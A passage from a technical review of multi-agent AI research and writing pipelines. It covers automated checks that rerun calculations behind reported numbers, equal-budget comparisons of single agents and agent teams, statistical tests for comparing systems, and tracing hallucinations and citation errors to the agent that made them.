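Two more rules prevent the writer from making up a recipe to fit the number. The recipe must read raw data files that haven't changed since the session began, and it can't use written notes as evidence. It also can't contain the printed number or do any rounding itself. A new number without a recipe fails unless it is a whole number below 10, which the program ignores.

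The researchers tested the recipes on errors that models made while writing, rather than planted ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised papers about ten research projects, adding or changing 1,192 numbers. Two models independently audited 300 of these numbers, chosen at random, against the raw data without seeing the recipes. Both auditors judged 13 wrong and 193 right, while the rest were disputed or weren't factual claims. Rerunning the recipes exposed 12 of the 13 errors. A more careful lookup, which matched labels as well as values, found only one, because the writing models had mostly calculated new results that weren't stored anywhere.

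Both methods flagged about one in eight correct numbers. Some of the recipe check's false alarms occurred because a recipe was missing or read a written note. A writer could fix either problem during a normal session.

People then recalculated 122 of the numbers, including all the suspected errors, and found 16 mistakes. The recipes had exposed 14 of them. In the other two, the recipe had correctly calculated the wrong quantity. For example, one paper reported 14 data series and its recipe also counted 14, but two were variants of others, so only 12 were distinct. The program can't detect this because it doesn't compare the recipe with the meaning of the sentence. A separate audit by Claude Opus 5.5 found 12 of the 16 mistakes, and the two methods together found all 16.

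Showing the recipe to a reviewer can spread this kind of mistake. In an earlier audit, the models could read the recipes and reported 40 errors. A second audit without the recipes contradicted 17 of these, and in about ten cases the first auditor had followed a recipe for a slightly different quantity. It is probably safer for a reviewer to work out a number before looking at the writer's calculation.

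### Before, during or after the edit

In many writing systems, a model reviews and scores the finished draft, and the system keeps a revision if the score doesn't fall. *PaperAnchor* tested whether wrong numbers affect these scores by having three Claude models review 60 recent papers. In one version of each paper, the researchers had changed five numbers to contradict the rest of the text.

Between 92% and 98% of the reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three models, this drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. In some reviews, the model may have repeated a wrong number in its summary without noticing the error, so these percentages don't show how many errors the models detected. Still, the scores are clearly a weak indicator of accuracy. Claude Haiku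 5.5 gave almost the same average score even when the researchers had removed the experiments section and every table.

The next experiment compared running the check at different times. The researchers planted up to six errors in each of 24 drafts, for a total of 138. Most of the errors made a result of the paper's own method look 6% to 13% better, and the rest changed the last digit of a number. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to a review that also asked for new analyses.

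| Condition | Planted errors left per paper | New numbers per paper | Writer's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 30.6 | 7.1 |
| Writer may run the check | 2.96 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Placebo: random refusals | 2.71 | 12.1 | 16.5 |
| Final audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 38.9 | 14.0 |
| Automatic check, message after each edit | 0 | 13.4 | 8.7 |
| Automatic check, failed edits blocked | 0 | 12.6 | 19.9 |
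| Program fills in the numbers | 0 | 12.8 | 7.8 |

The check removed every error when it ran automatically, but made almost no difference when the writer had to choose to run it. Blocking edits that failed the check worked no better than sending a message, and took more than twice as many turns.

The placebo rejected edits to numbers at random, about as often as the blocking version did, and told the writer to make sure its numbers followed from the data. Most of the errors remained, so the interruptions alone can't explain the improvement. The writer needed to know which number was wrong and what value the data gave.

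With the automatic check, the writer still corrected all 96 errors that favoured the paper's own method when the prompt told it not to weaken the paper's headline results. Two other writers, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, also left no planted errors when they received automatic messages. With the optional check, Haiku left 0.83 errors per paper and Opus left none, but the researchers didn't record whether these writers ran the check and didn't test them without it.

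These perfect scores don't show how well the check finds errors in general. Every planted error contradicted a recipe that already worked, so the check was certain to detect it, and the experiment measured only whether writers act on a clear message. An error also counted as removed if the writer deleted the number, as Opus did with 7 of its 46 planted errors under the automatic check. Requiring recipes reduced the number of new results in each paper from about 31 to between 10 and 13, so greater accuracy may have come with somewhat less coverage.

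The final audit was nearly as effective, leaving 3 of the 138 errors, too few to show that checking at every edit removes more. However, the audit needed a second, larger model, which added 18.6 turns per paper to the writer's own. It also led the writer to change 14 numbers that were correct according to their recipes. Thirteen of these were in one paper, where the auditor and the recipe disagreed about which models to count. A recipe can calculate the wrong quantity, so some of those 13 changes may not have been mistakes.

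A late audit may be much less useful when the auditor has nothing to recalculate. *Vestrum* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds an agent, tested an auditor that compared every final answer with retrieved material. It changed 22 answers but improved only 2, and a broader version changed 17 and improved none. An adversary that ran tests on finished code improved results on two programming tasks, but it used 18 to 43 times as many tokens.

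### A check at every hand-off

*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) extends early checks to a whole pipeline, in which 30 agents turn a research project into a paper. Each agent hands over its work as a file in a fixed format, and a program checks the file before the next agent can use it. If the file fails, the agent that wrote it gets the reason and up to two chances to fix it. Nguyen and Bagci also built *PaperAnchor*, so the two sets of results don't confirm each other independently.

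The program checks whatever it can without a model. It reruns the number recipes, confirms that quotations appear in the abstracts it has downloaded, and rejects a result labelled significant if its p-value is not below 0.05. Two model reviewers handle questions of meaning. The citation auditor checks whether a cited paper's abstract supports the sentence that cites it. The claim auditor compares the draft with a ledger of the claims that the data supports and how far each one extends.

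In five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors and raised 8 false alarms. In one false alarm, a check flagged a statement that a result was not significant as a claim of significance. Many of the 85 errors were faults in page layout or file format, so the count doesn't measure factual accuracy.

Nguyen and Bagci tested the two auditors by changing a finished paper so that five citations pointed to the wrong papers and six claims went beyond the evidence. One altered sentence extended a result from one dataset to two. The auditors found all 11 errors in each of three runs. They flagged none of the untouched citations and only 2 of the untouched claims, out of 19 in each run.

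The auditors did less well on the system's own mistakes. Two people checked five finished papers, two by ScientistCrew and three by a single agent, and found only one wrong number out of 618, in one of the single agent's papers. The most common problem was claims broader than the study supported. For example, one ScientistCrew abstract made a claim about "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression.

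The claim auditor had approved a similar sentence because it matched a ledger entry about logistic regression. Without the ledger, the same auditor flagged the sentence. As with the incomplete register of standards, the reviewer apparently relied on the record and missed a problem it could otherwise detect.

Nguyen and Bagci then added to the ledger a list of what the study had not tested, such as other linear classifiers. The new auditor caught four of the five overly broad sentences in the papers, up from three, and flagged slightly fewer acceptable ones. A program that only searched for the listed terms caught two. But the researchers had written these rules after seeing the errors, and five sentences are too few for a reliable comparison.

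It isn't clear that all these checks made the papers more accurate. On the two projects that both systems wrote about, ScientistCrew and the single agent each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, though ScientistCrew used about 90 times as many output tokens. With only four papers, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Code, readers and what escapes both

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared a program with a model at checking the same numbers. For each number in a paper, the program finds matching values in an agent's files and compares their labels with the words around the number. It accepts the number only if the labels match well enough, and better than they do for any of ten slightly different values. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged each number from the surrounding text and the three best matches in the files.

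| | Program | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported numbers rejected | 46 of 53 (87%) | 34 of 53 (64%) |
| Supported numbers rejected | 80 of 158 (51%) | about 8 of 158 (5%) |

The program let through far fewer unsupported numbers, but it also rejected half of the supported ones. It would reject a larger share of them in an ordinary sample, because the researchers deliberately included many numbers that it accepted. Its approval is therefore useful, but a number it rejects just needs further checking. Of the 129 numbers the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the program and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of those were supported.

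Code is most reliable when the question is exact and the data is complete. It can check whether a number follows from a stated calculation, whether a quotation appears in a source, whether a complete register lists a document as replaced, and whether a reference exists. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) argues against having the model that wrote a reference check whether it exists, because the model would judge it with the same blind spots. But many statements in a general research report have no data file or register to check them against, so these checks would cover only part of the text.

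A person or model with the sources has to decide whether a passage supports a claim, whether a recipe calculates what the sentence describes, and whether a conclusion goes further than the evidence. Making these judgments also requires enough of the source text. ScientistCrew's citation auditor has only abstracts, so it can't verify a claim that depends on the body of a cited paper.

Some errors escape both the program and the reader because they rely on the same faulty material. A recipe that counted the documents in the archive's search results would return 20, and a reader of those results would agree. Finding the other 4,752 requires comparing the tool's output with what its code does. Jeffries had two coding agents make this comparison across the whole system, and they reported twelve more misleading outputs that its developers hadn't catalogued.

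## Controlled comparisons of ways to organise agents

ScientistCrew used about 90 times as many output tokens as a single agent, so even a clear win would not have shown that its way of organising agents was better. A fair comparison changes only how the agents work together.

### What has to stay the same

Every system in the comparison needs the same model, tools and tasks, equally careful prompts, and the same budget.

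Switching models can affect scores more than a large change in token use. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test of financial research, deepseek-v4.1-flash used about 2.7 times as many tokens as gpt-6.1-sol but scored less than half as high. Prompts can also have a large effect. Longer instructions doubled one reviewer's detection rate in the planted-error tests, so a developer who spends far more time on a team's prompts than on the single agent's will probably find that teamwork helps, even if the difference comes from the prompts.

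The budget is the hardest to equalise, because a team normally does more work. For example, in a 2025 account of its commercial research system, Anthropic reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It also reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If the test was typical, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

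Anthropic says such teams succeed mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A team may still be the only practical way to use more tokens, because a single agent eventually fills its context, the text it can take into account at once. In one example, the team found the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

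Anthropic is reporting on its own product here. It gives the size of the gain but not the two scores behind it, and outsiders can't rerun the test. The report is good evidence that a team can do useful work that one agent didn't manage, but it can't show that the team would do better than one agent on the same budget. Anthropic also says that teams are a poor fit for some tasks, including most programming, where the parts depend heavily on each other.

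### Accuracy at a fixed budget

Jung, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *FUTUREWEAVER*, measure accuracy at a fixed budget, or Acc@B. Each of $N$ questions has a spending limit $B$. A system that reaches the limit has to stop and answer immediately. If $y_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $c_i$ is what the system spent on it, then

$$\text{Acc@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i, \qquad c_i \le B \text{ for every } i.$$

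On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, a standard agent loop with Claude models got 35.8% right at every spending limit from $0.20 to $0.50 per question. FutureWeaver, which plans ahead which agents to call within the limit, got 38.9% right at $0.20 and 48.1% at $0.50, so its lead grew from 3 percentage points to 12.

But equal limits don't guarantee equal spending. The standard loop's average cost levelled off well below the larger limits, so it may have stopped too early. FutureWeaver also practised on 30 questions beforehand, and the limit per question excludes the cost of that practice.

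The winner can also depend on which tokens are counted. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and a sequence of agents the same allowance of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require combining several facts.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequence of agents |
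|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3% | 46.2% |
| 500 | 48.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 50.7% |
| 2,000 | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| 5,000 | 54.5% | 52.4% |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 51.6% |

With an allowance of 100 tokens, the sequence of agents did much better than the single agent, but it also wrote 527 words of visible text per question, against 138. The allowance didn't cover visible text, so the agents could have done much of their reasoning there. From 1,000 tokens upwards, the single agent was ahead while writing about half as much visible text, although only its lead at 1,000 is clearly outside the margin of error. A writing pipeline could avoid this problem by limiting the total bill, which covers everything the agents read and write.

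Some studies instead divide the score by the number of tokens used. By this measure, *CuriousTogether* (2026) found a single agent most efficient at answering questions and teams most efficient at writing stories. The ratio can favour a system that needs few tokens but isn't good enough to use. An agent that scores 50 with 10,000 tokens has a better ratio than one that scores 90 with 30,000, but a reader who needs a reliable report would want the second.

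### Five architectures on six benchmarks

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations in the April 2026 version, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five architectures. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The architectures were a single agent, independent agents, centralized teams with an orchestrator, decentralized teams that debated, and hybrid teams with both an orchestrator and direct messages between workers. The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change for two of the teams.

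| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts in web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
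| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The 80.8% increase is relative, from 34.9% to 63.1%. Adding agents changed results by an average of −0.3% across all teams and benchmarks, but it had large effects on particular tasks.

The traces suggest that this is because financial analysis is easier to divide among agents than crafting in Minecraft. One agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and completed the craft. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent had necessary work.

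The budgets were less equal than the design suggests. Kim and colleagues report matching the systems at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could take 45 between them. The published figures for successes per 1,000 tokens also imply that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. This extra work could explain part of the teams' gain in financial analysis. It makes their losses in PlanCraft more convincing, because they did worse there even with the extra work.

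### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 7.8 for decentralized ones. The 17.2 figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed more than half of the tasks.

The figure is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. A separate measure compares the failures themselves:

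$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks a single agent fails}}.$$

Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralized teams, the ratio was 1.01. Centralized teams did better than independent teams by both measures, but the gap in failure rates was far smaller than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4.

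The larger figures have other weaknesses. The researchers used a single value for each architecture across all benchmarks, and this value had no significant effect on performance once they accounted for other factors. Independent agents have the highest value, but it is unclear why, since they don't coordinate and the researchers recorded no coordination failures among them. The result for independent agents also depends on their final step, which joined outputs without comparing them. A pipeline whose last agent looks for contradictions might do better.

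The study's classification of errors is more directly useful for writing. One type of error was failing to use a fact established earlier in the task. Its rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralized ones. An orchestrator that sees every agent's results can apparently prevent many of these omissions.

### How well the results predict other cases

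Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts performance from the model's ability, the task and the measured properties of the team. Its fit, $R^2$, compares the formula's squared errors with those from always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the actual score of a configuration, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted score and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect formula would have an $R^2$ of 1. This one had an $R^2$ of 0.373 on configurations left out of the fitting, so it accounted for about 37% of the variation. A simpler version that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little.

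The formula correctly predicted the best of the five architectures for 87% of the held-out configurations, but those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When the researchers applied it to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best each time, but it never was.

The paper's main rule of thumb is that teams stop helping once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to improve, but the statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The formula's term for this rule was no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The term that remained significant shows only that systems score higher on tasks on which single agents do well. Decentralized teams also gained 5.6%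 on WorkBench, even though the single agent was well above the threshold there.

None of the six benchmarks involves writing a long document. Financial analysis is the closest, because it requires gathering evidence from several sources. A report also has to be consistent from beginning to end, which may be harder for a team whose members each see only part of it.

### A single agent with the team's budget

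*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does include long-form writing. In one of its eight tasks, the system reads several research papers and writes a survey article. The orchestrator chooses a model for each subagent from a pool of six and can't do any of the work itself.

To test whether the team's advantage came from its budget, the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both as an orchestrator and as a single agent on four tasks. The single agent could reason, reflect and revise until it had spent as much as the team did on average. The team still did better on three tasks: understanding many documents, wide web searches and survey writing. It had no advantage on the fourth, finding the causes of software failures, where it scored 2.0 and the single agent scored 3.2 even without the larger budget.

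The scores for survey writing, out of 100, show how much depends on the models.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 26.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone, with the team's budget | 31.3 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 33.4 |
| Team led by Qwen3-30B | 26.9 |
| Team led by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.5 |
| Team led by GPT-5.4 | 48.2 |
| Team led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7 |

Claude Haiku's team scored 14.3 points more than Claude Haiku alone. About 5 of those points come from the team's larger budget and about 9 from working as a team. The gain is unlikely to be luck, because the team's scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across five runs.

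The team's 9-point lead doesn't necessarily come from teamwork, though. The team could use GPT-5-mini, which did better alone than Claude Haiku did with the larger budget. A cleaner test would have given every subagent the same model as the single agent. The single agent may also have used its extra budget badly, since research agents often damage their own reports when they revise them. A third of the score is for length control, so part of the lead may come from that rather than from accuracy or writing quality.

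A good orchestrator seems essential. All ten teams in the study had the same pool of subagents, but their survey scores ranged from 26.9 to 58.7. Three scored lower than GPT-5-mini, one of those subagents, did by itself.

### Simulated plans

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tests plans for organising agents without running the agents. Running teams is expensive, and a bad result could come from either the plan or the agents that carried it out. A model receives a list of subtasks and what information each one needs from the others. It assigns the subtasks to agents and decides how much of each result to pass on. A simulator then uses fixed rules to calculate the resulting quality, time and token use. For example, if the plan doesn't pass a result to an agent that needs it, the simulator halves the quality of that input.

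The researchers compared simulated scores with the quality of real runs in Claude Code. Across six models the correlation was 0.816, and the simulation used only 1.3% of the tokens. With so few models, however, the correlation was barely significant (p = 0.047), and it fell to 0.42 without Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini. Simulated time and token use predicted the real figures poorly, even though they make up two-thirds of the simulated score. The simulator may be useful for rejecting bad plans without running them, but choosing between good ones still requires a real run.

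The simulations also suggest that a team helps more when each agent has a small context. With 16,000 tokens per agent, average simulated quality was 0.73 for teams and 0.42 for a single agent, which had to keep compressing its notes. With 128,000 tokens, the averages were 0.86 and 0.85. This pattern partly follows from the simulator's rule that compression loses information, but it also fits Anthropic's explanation. A team's advantage in writing reports could therefore shrink as models learn to handle more text.

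Passing information between agents mattered more than the number of agents. In plans with 100 subtasks, quality was almost uncorrelated with the number of agents (−0.02) but correlated at 0.61 with the share of necessary transfers that the plan included. In a writing pipeline, a missing transfer might mean that the agent writing the conclusion never receives a correction made in chapter two. Missing transfers ranged from fewer than 0.1 per plan for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.7 for Doubao.

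### Comparisons on reports

Most comparisons of report-writing systems test complete products. For example, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* says its pipeline scored 0.3 points higher on DeepResearch Bench than the best of three commercial systems. The systems differ in their models and training, and the LongCat team acknowledges that such scores don't isolate the pipeline's contribution.

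Studies that change one part of a pipeline are more informative. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), one agent collects evidence in files and another writes the report from them. Report quality fell when the researchers merged the two into a single agent that browsed and wrote in the same session, apparently because it began writing before it had read enough. Having the writer produce the whole report at once, instead of section by section, lowered its scores by 8.8 points for insight, 4.9 for comprehensiveness and 4.8 for readability. A single agent can also write section by section, so a fair single-agent baseline should do so. Otherwise, a gain from writing in sections would look like a gain from using several agents.

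*ScholarPeer* (2026) removes one stage at a time from a pipeline that writes reviews of scientific papers. It measures how often a judge prefers the pipeline's review to a competing system's across 200 papers.

| Version | Preferred |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 85% |
| Without the history of the field | 81% |
| Without the literature review | 79% |
| Without the search for missing comparisons | 76% |
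| Without the summary | 75% |
| Without questions and answers about the paper | 59% |

The question-and-answer stage clearly contributes most. The 4-point drop from removing the history is small enough to be due to chance. Adding the drops together doesn't give the stages' combined contribution, because one stage may partly compensate for the loss of another.

Adding agents of the same kind soon stops helping. *MARCH* (2026) tested groups of 1 to 20 agents, which discuss draft reports, on 100 chest scans. Five agents matched the wording of the reference reports most closely, ten had a slightly better F1, and twenty did slightly worse. Larger groups also cost more, so a comparison on equal budgets would probably favour smaller ones.

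### Designing a test for a writing pipeline

To test whether its pipeline of researcher, writer and reviewer agents produces better reports than a single agent, a company would start by giving both systems the same briefs. Each brief is a request with any material the writer should use. The briefs should resemble the company's real work and include some that one agent can easily handle. Otherwise the test may contain only the broad questions on which teams of agents do best.

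The developers shouldn't see these briefs while they adjust their prompts. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial competition that shows why. All teams used the same model. One track let them change only the plan and the other only how agents carried it out, which is a good way to isolate one part of a system. But in the second track, scores on the 11 public tasks had no detectable relation to scores on 11 hidden ones (a rank correlation of −0.13 across 13 entries), so the public scores would not have helped a developer choose a system that did well on the hidden tasks.

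The company should also decide how to score the reports before seeing any results. Patel and colleagues recalculated the competition's ranking with 80 combinations of weights, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. A simple rule is to call a report acceptable if it contains every essential point and at least, say, 95% of its claims are true. Graders should receive the reports in random order, in a uniform format and without the name of the system.

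Each system should write several reports for each brief, because the quality of its reports can vary from run to run. The comparison also needs a variety of briefs. Five reports on each of 20 briefs show how consistent a system is on those 20, but give much less evidence of how well it would do on others.

The single agent needs the same budget as the pipeline and a sensible way to spend it, such as reading more sources or writing several drafts and choosing the best. The company can then remove one stage at a time, as in *ScholarPeer*. It should run each shortened pipeline twice, once with the saved money unspent and once with it given to the remaining stages. If the reports are just as good when the reviewer's budget goes to the researchers instead, the reviewer isn't worth its cost.

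Finally, the company can calculate the cost per acceptable document. If a report costs $c$ to produce and $v$ to check, and a share $p$ of reports is acceptable, the expected cost is

$$\frac{c+v}{p}.$$

Suppose a company discards unacceptable reports and tries again, and its checks are reliable. Suppose also that the single agent costs $2 per report and half of its reports are acceptable, while the pipeline costs $5 per report and 65% are acceptable. Without the cost of checking, an acceptable report costs an average of $4.00 from the single agent and $7.69 from the pipeline. If a person spends $20 worth of time checking each report, the averages rise to $44.00 and $38.46. The pipeline is cheaper once a check costs more than $8, because the person has to check fewer reports to get an acceptable one.

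### How large a lead has to be

Suppose the company tests systems A and B once on each of 100 briefs.

| | B acceptable | B not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acceptable | 45 | 18 | 63 |
| A not acceptable | 8 | 29 | 37 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

A leads by 63% to 53%. The 74 briefs on which both passed or both failed don't help to decide which system is better. On the other 26, A alone passed 18 times and B alone 8 times. If the systems were equally good, each of these 26 briefs would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

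$$p = 2\sum_{k=18}^{26}\binom{26}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{26} \approx 0.076.$$

Equally good systems would therefore produce a split like this about once in 13 tests. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the ten-point lead is encouraging but not conclusive. If B had failed one of its eight briefs and A had passed it instead, $p$ would be 0.029, so the results on a single brief could determine whether the lead is significant. With 200 briefs and the same proportions, the split would be 36 to 16 and $p$ would be about 0.008.

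This calculation, the exact McNemar test, works because both systems received the same briefs. If the company had tested them on two separate sets of 100, the same scores would have given a $p$ of about 0.15, because one system might have received easier briefs.

Testing more systems makes it more likely that one will come out ahead by chance. Five arrangements give ten possible pairs to compare, and ten independent tests at the 0.05 threshold would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The company should therefore choose its main comparison before testing, or test the apparent winner again on new briefs.

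## Tracing errors back to the agent that made them

In one test of AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, citation recall was only 58.7%, but that score doesn't show which agent to fix. The unsupported claims could have come from the search tool, the agents that write research notes, or the orchestrator that assembles and edits the report. Traces can help tell these apart.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August 2026, gives an example. An AI-Q report stated that the US Space Force planned to add data on objects near the Moon to shared databases, and it cited three real articles. The orchestrator, which did the final editing, had taken the plan and the citations from a research note. The agent that wrote the note had taken the plan from the search tool's summary of several web pages, but none of those pages mentioned such a plan.

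The mistake therefore came from the search tool, and the other two agents repeated it unchanged. Telling the orchestrator to stick to its notes wouldn't have helped, because it had already done so.

### Testing an agent against its own inputs

The researchers automated this backward search. The procedure checks only whether each agent's output follows from its input, so an agent that repeats an earlier agent's mistake isn't at fault. Checking an output against one agent's input is also much easier than comparing a sentence with the hundreds of pages the whole system may have read.

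For each sentence that needs a source, GPT-5 mini makes up to four checks:

1. It copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence, and a program confirms that the passages really appear there. If they don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
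3. It looks for citations that belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these aren't enough to support it, the sentence has insufficient citations. Otherwise it passes.

These are examples of each error from AI-Q's traces.

| Error | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Invented a procedure for a cloud-computing service, with commands that the cited manual doesn't contain |
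| Uncited input | Explained how a type of trading model works, using a research note that gave no source |
| Uncited output | Paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation |
| Insufficient citations | Cited a press release for a $1 billion investment, but not the documents behind the claim that this was 0.5% of annual income |

A hallucination in this sense can be true, since an agent fails the first check if it adds a true fact from its training. In one AI-Q report, the procedure flagged some points that the cited page did discuss, although the orchestrator had never received that part of the page. An agent that copies a false statement from a cited note, however, passes all four checks.

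### Mistake rates in three research systems

The researchers tested AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. They took up to ten sentences per agent from each of 20 research requests, about 200 for most agents. The table shows how often each agent made one of the errors. The note writers search and summarise what they find. MS-Agent also has an agent that writes the report's chapters.

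| Agent and output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool: extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Search tool: summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Search tool: summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Note writer | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter writer | – | 61.6% | – |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one document at a time made by far the fewest mistakes. Combining several documents seems to be much harder, though the comparison isn't controlled, because the summaries came from different models. The test for extracts is also easier, because they are copied from a known page and the only check is whether the full page supports them.

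The type of mistake seems to depend on the model. AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models as orchestrators than as note writers. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's note writers but 31% of those by its orchestrator. In MS-Agent, the shares were 92% for note writers and 0% for the orchestrator. TrajectoryKit runs the small model gpt-oss-20b in every role, and hallucinations were the most common mistake in all of them.

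### Where the errors in the final report began

Many of an agent's sentences never reach the final report, so the researchers also traced each unsupported sentence in the finished reports backwards. They tested the orchestrator first. If it passed, they tested the agent that had written the supporting passage, and continued until an agent failed or they reached a web page.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator, 14.8% with the note writers and 0.4% with the search tool. In MS-Agent, 52.6% began with the orchestrator and the rest with the chapter writer. In TrajectoryKit, all of the errors began with the orchestrator.

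AI-Q's note writers made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but they were assigned only a small share of the errors. One reason is that the report doesn't use everything in the notes. Another is that the procedure checks the agents from last to first and stops at the first one that failed. If a note writer invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the procedure attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% may therefore understate how many of the errors involved an earlier agent.

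About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. Almost all of the MS-Agent orchestrator's errors were also citation errors. Some of its reports cited the numbers of internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. Each note lists its sources, so an ordinary program could probably fix these citations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, typically a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it. TrajectoryKit scored about as well as MS-Agent on the benchmark's measure of report quality, so a general quality score would not have revealed the difference.

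### How reliable the labels are

Graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q in the same way as the automatic procedure. Two people labelled each sentence, and a third settled any disagreements. The procedure gave the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa takes into account:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

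Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The procedure's kappa was 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. The two people who independently labelled each sentence had a kappa of 0.71, so the task is difficult for people too.

With only 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. Small differences between agents are therefore weak evidence, and we can't conclude that AI-Q's note writers (70.8%) are worse than its several-page summaries (62.0%). Mislabelling is unlikely, however, to explain the much larger gap between the note writers and the one-page extracts (3.8%).

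Tracing an error through several agents adds uncertainty, because each step depends on finding the right supporting passage. The procedure chose the same passages as the students for 75% of the relevant sentences.

### Two changes to AI-Q

The researchers used these results to choose two changes, which they tested separately on 50 requests. One replaced the unreliable research notes with the extracts from the pages the notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use uncited information.

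| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each change raised citation recall by about five percentage points without a noticeable effect on quality. However, the standard errors of the recall figures are 3 to 4 points, so gains of this size could be due to chance. Comparing the results request by request would be more sensitive.

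The evidence is better that the instruction affected the type of error it was meant to reduce. Uncited outputs fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the orchestrator was probably adding citations that didn't fully support its sentences.

### Lists of failures and decisive steps

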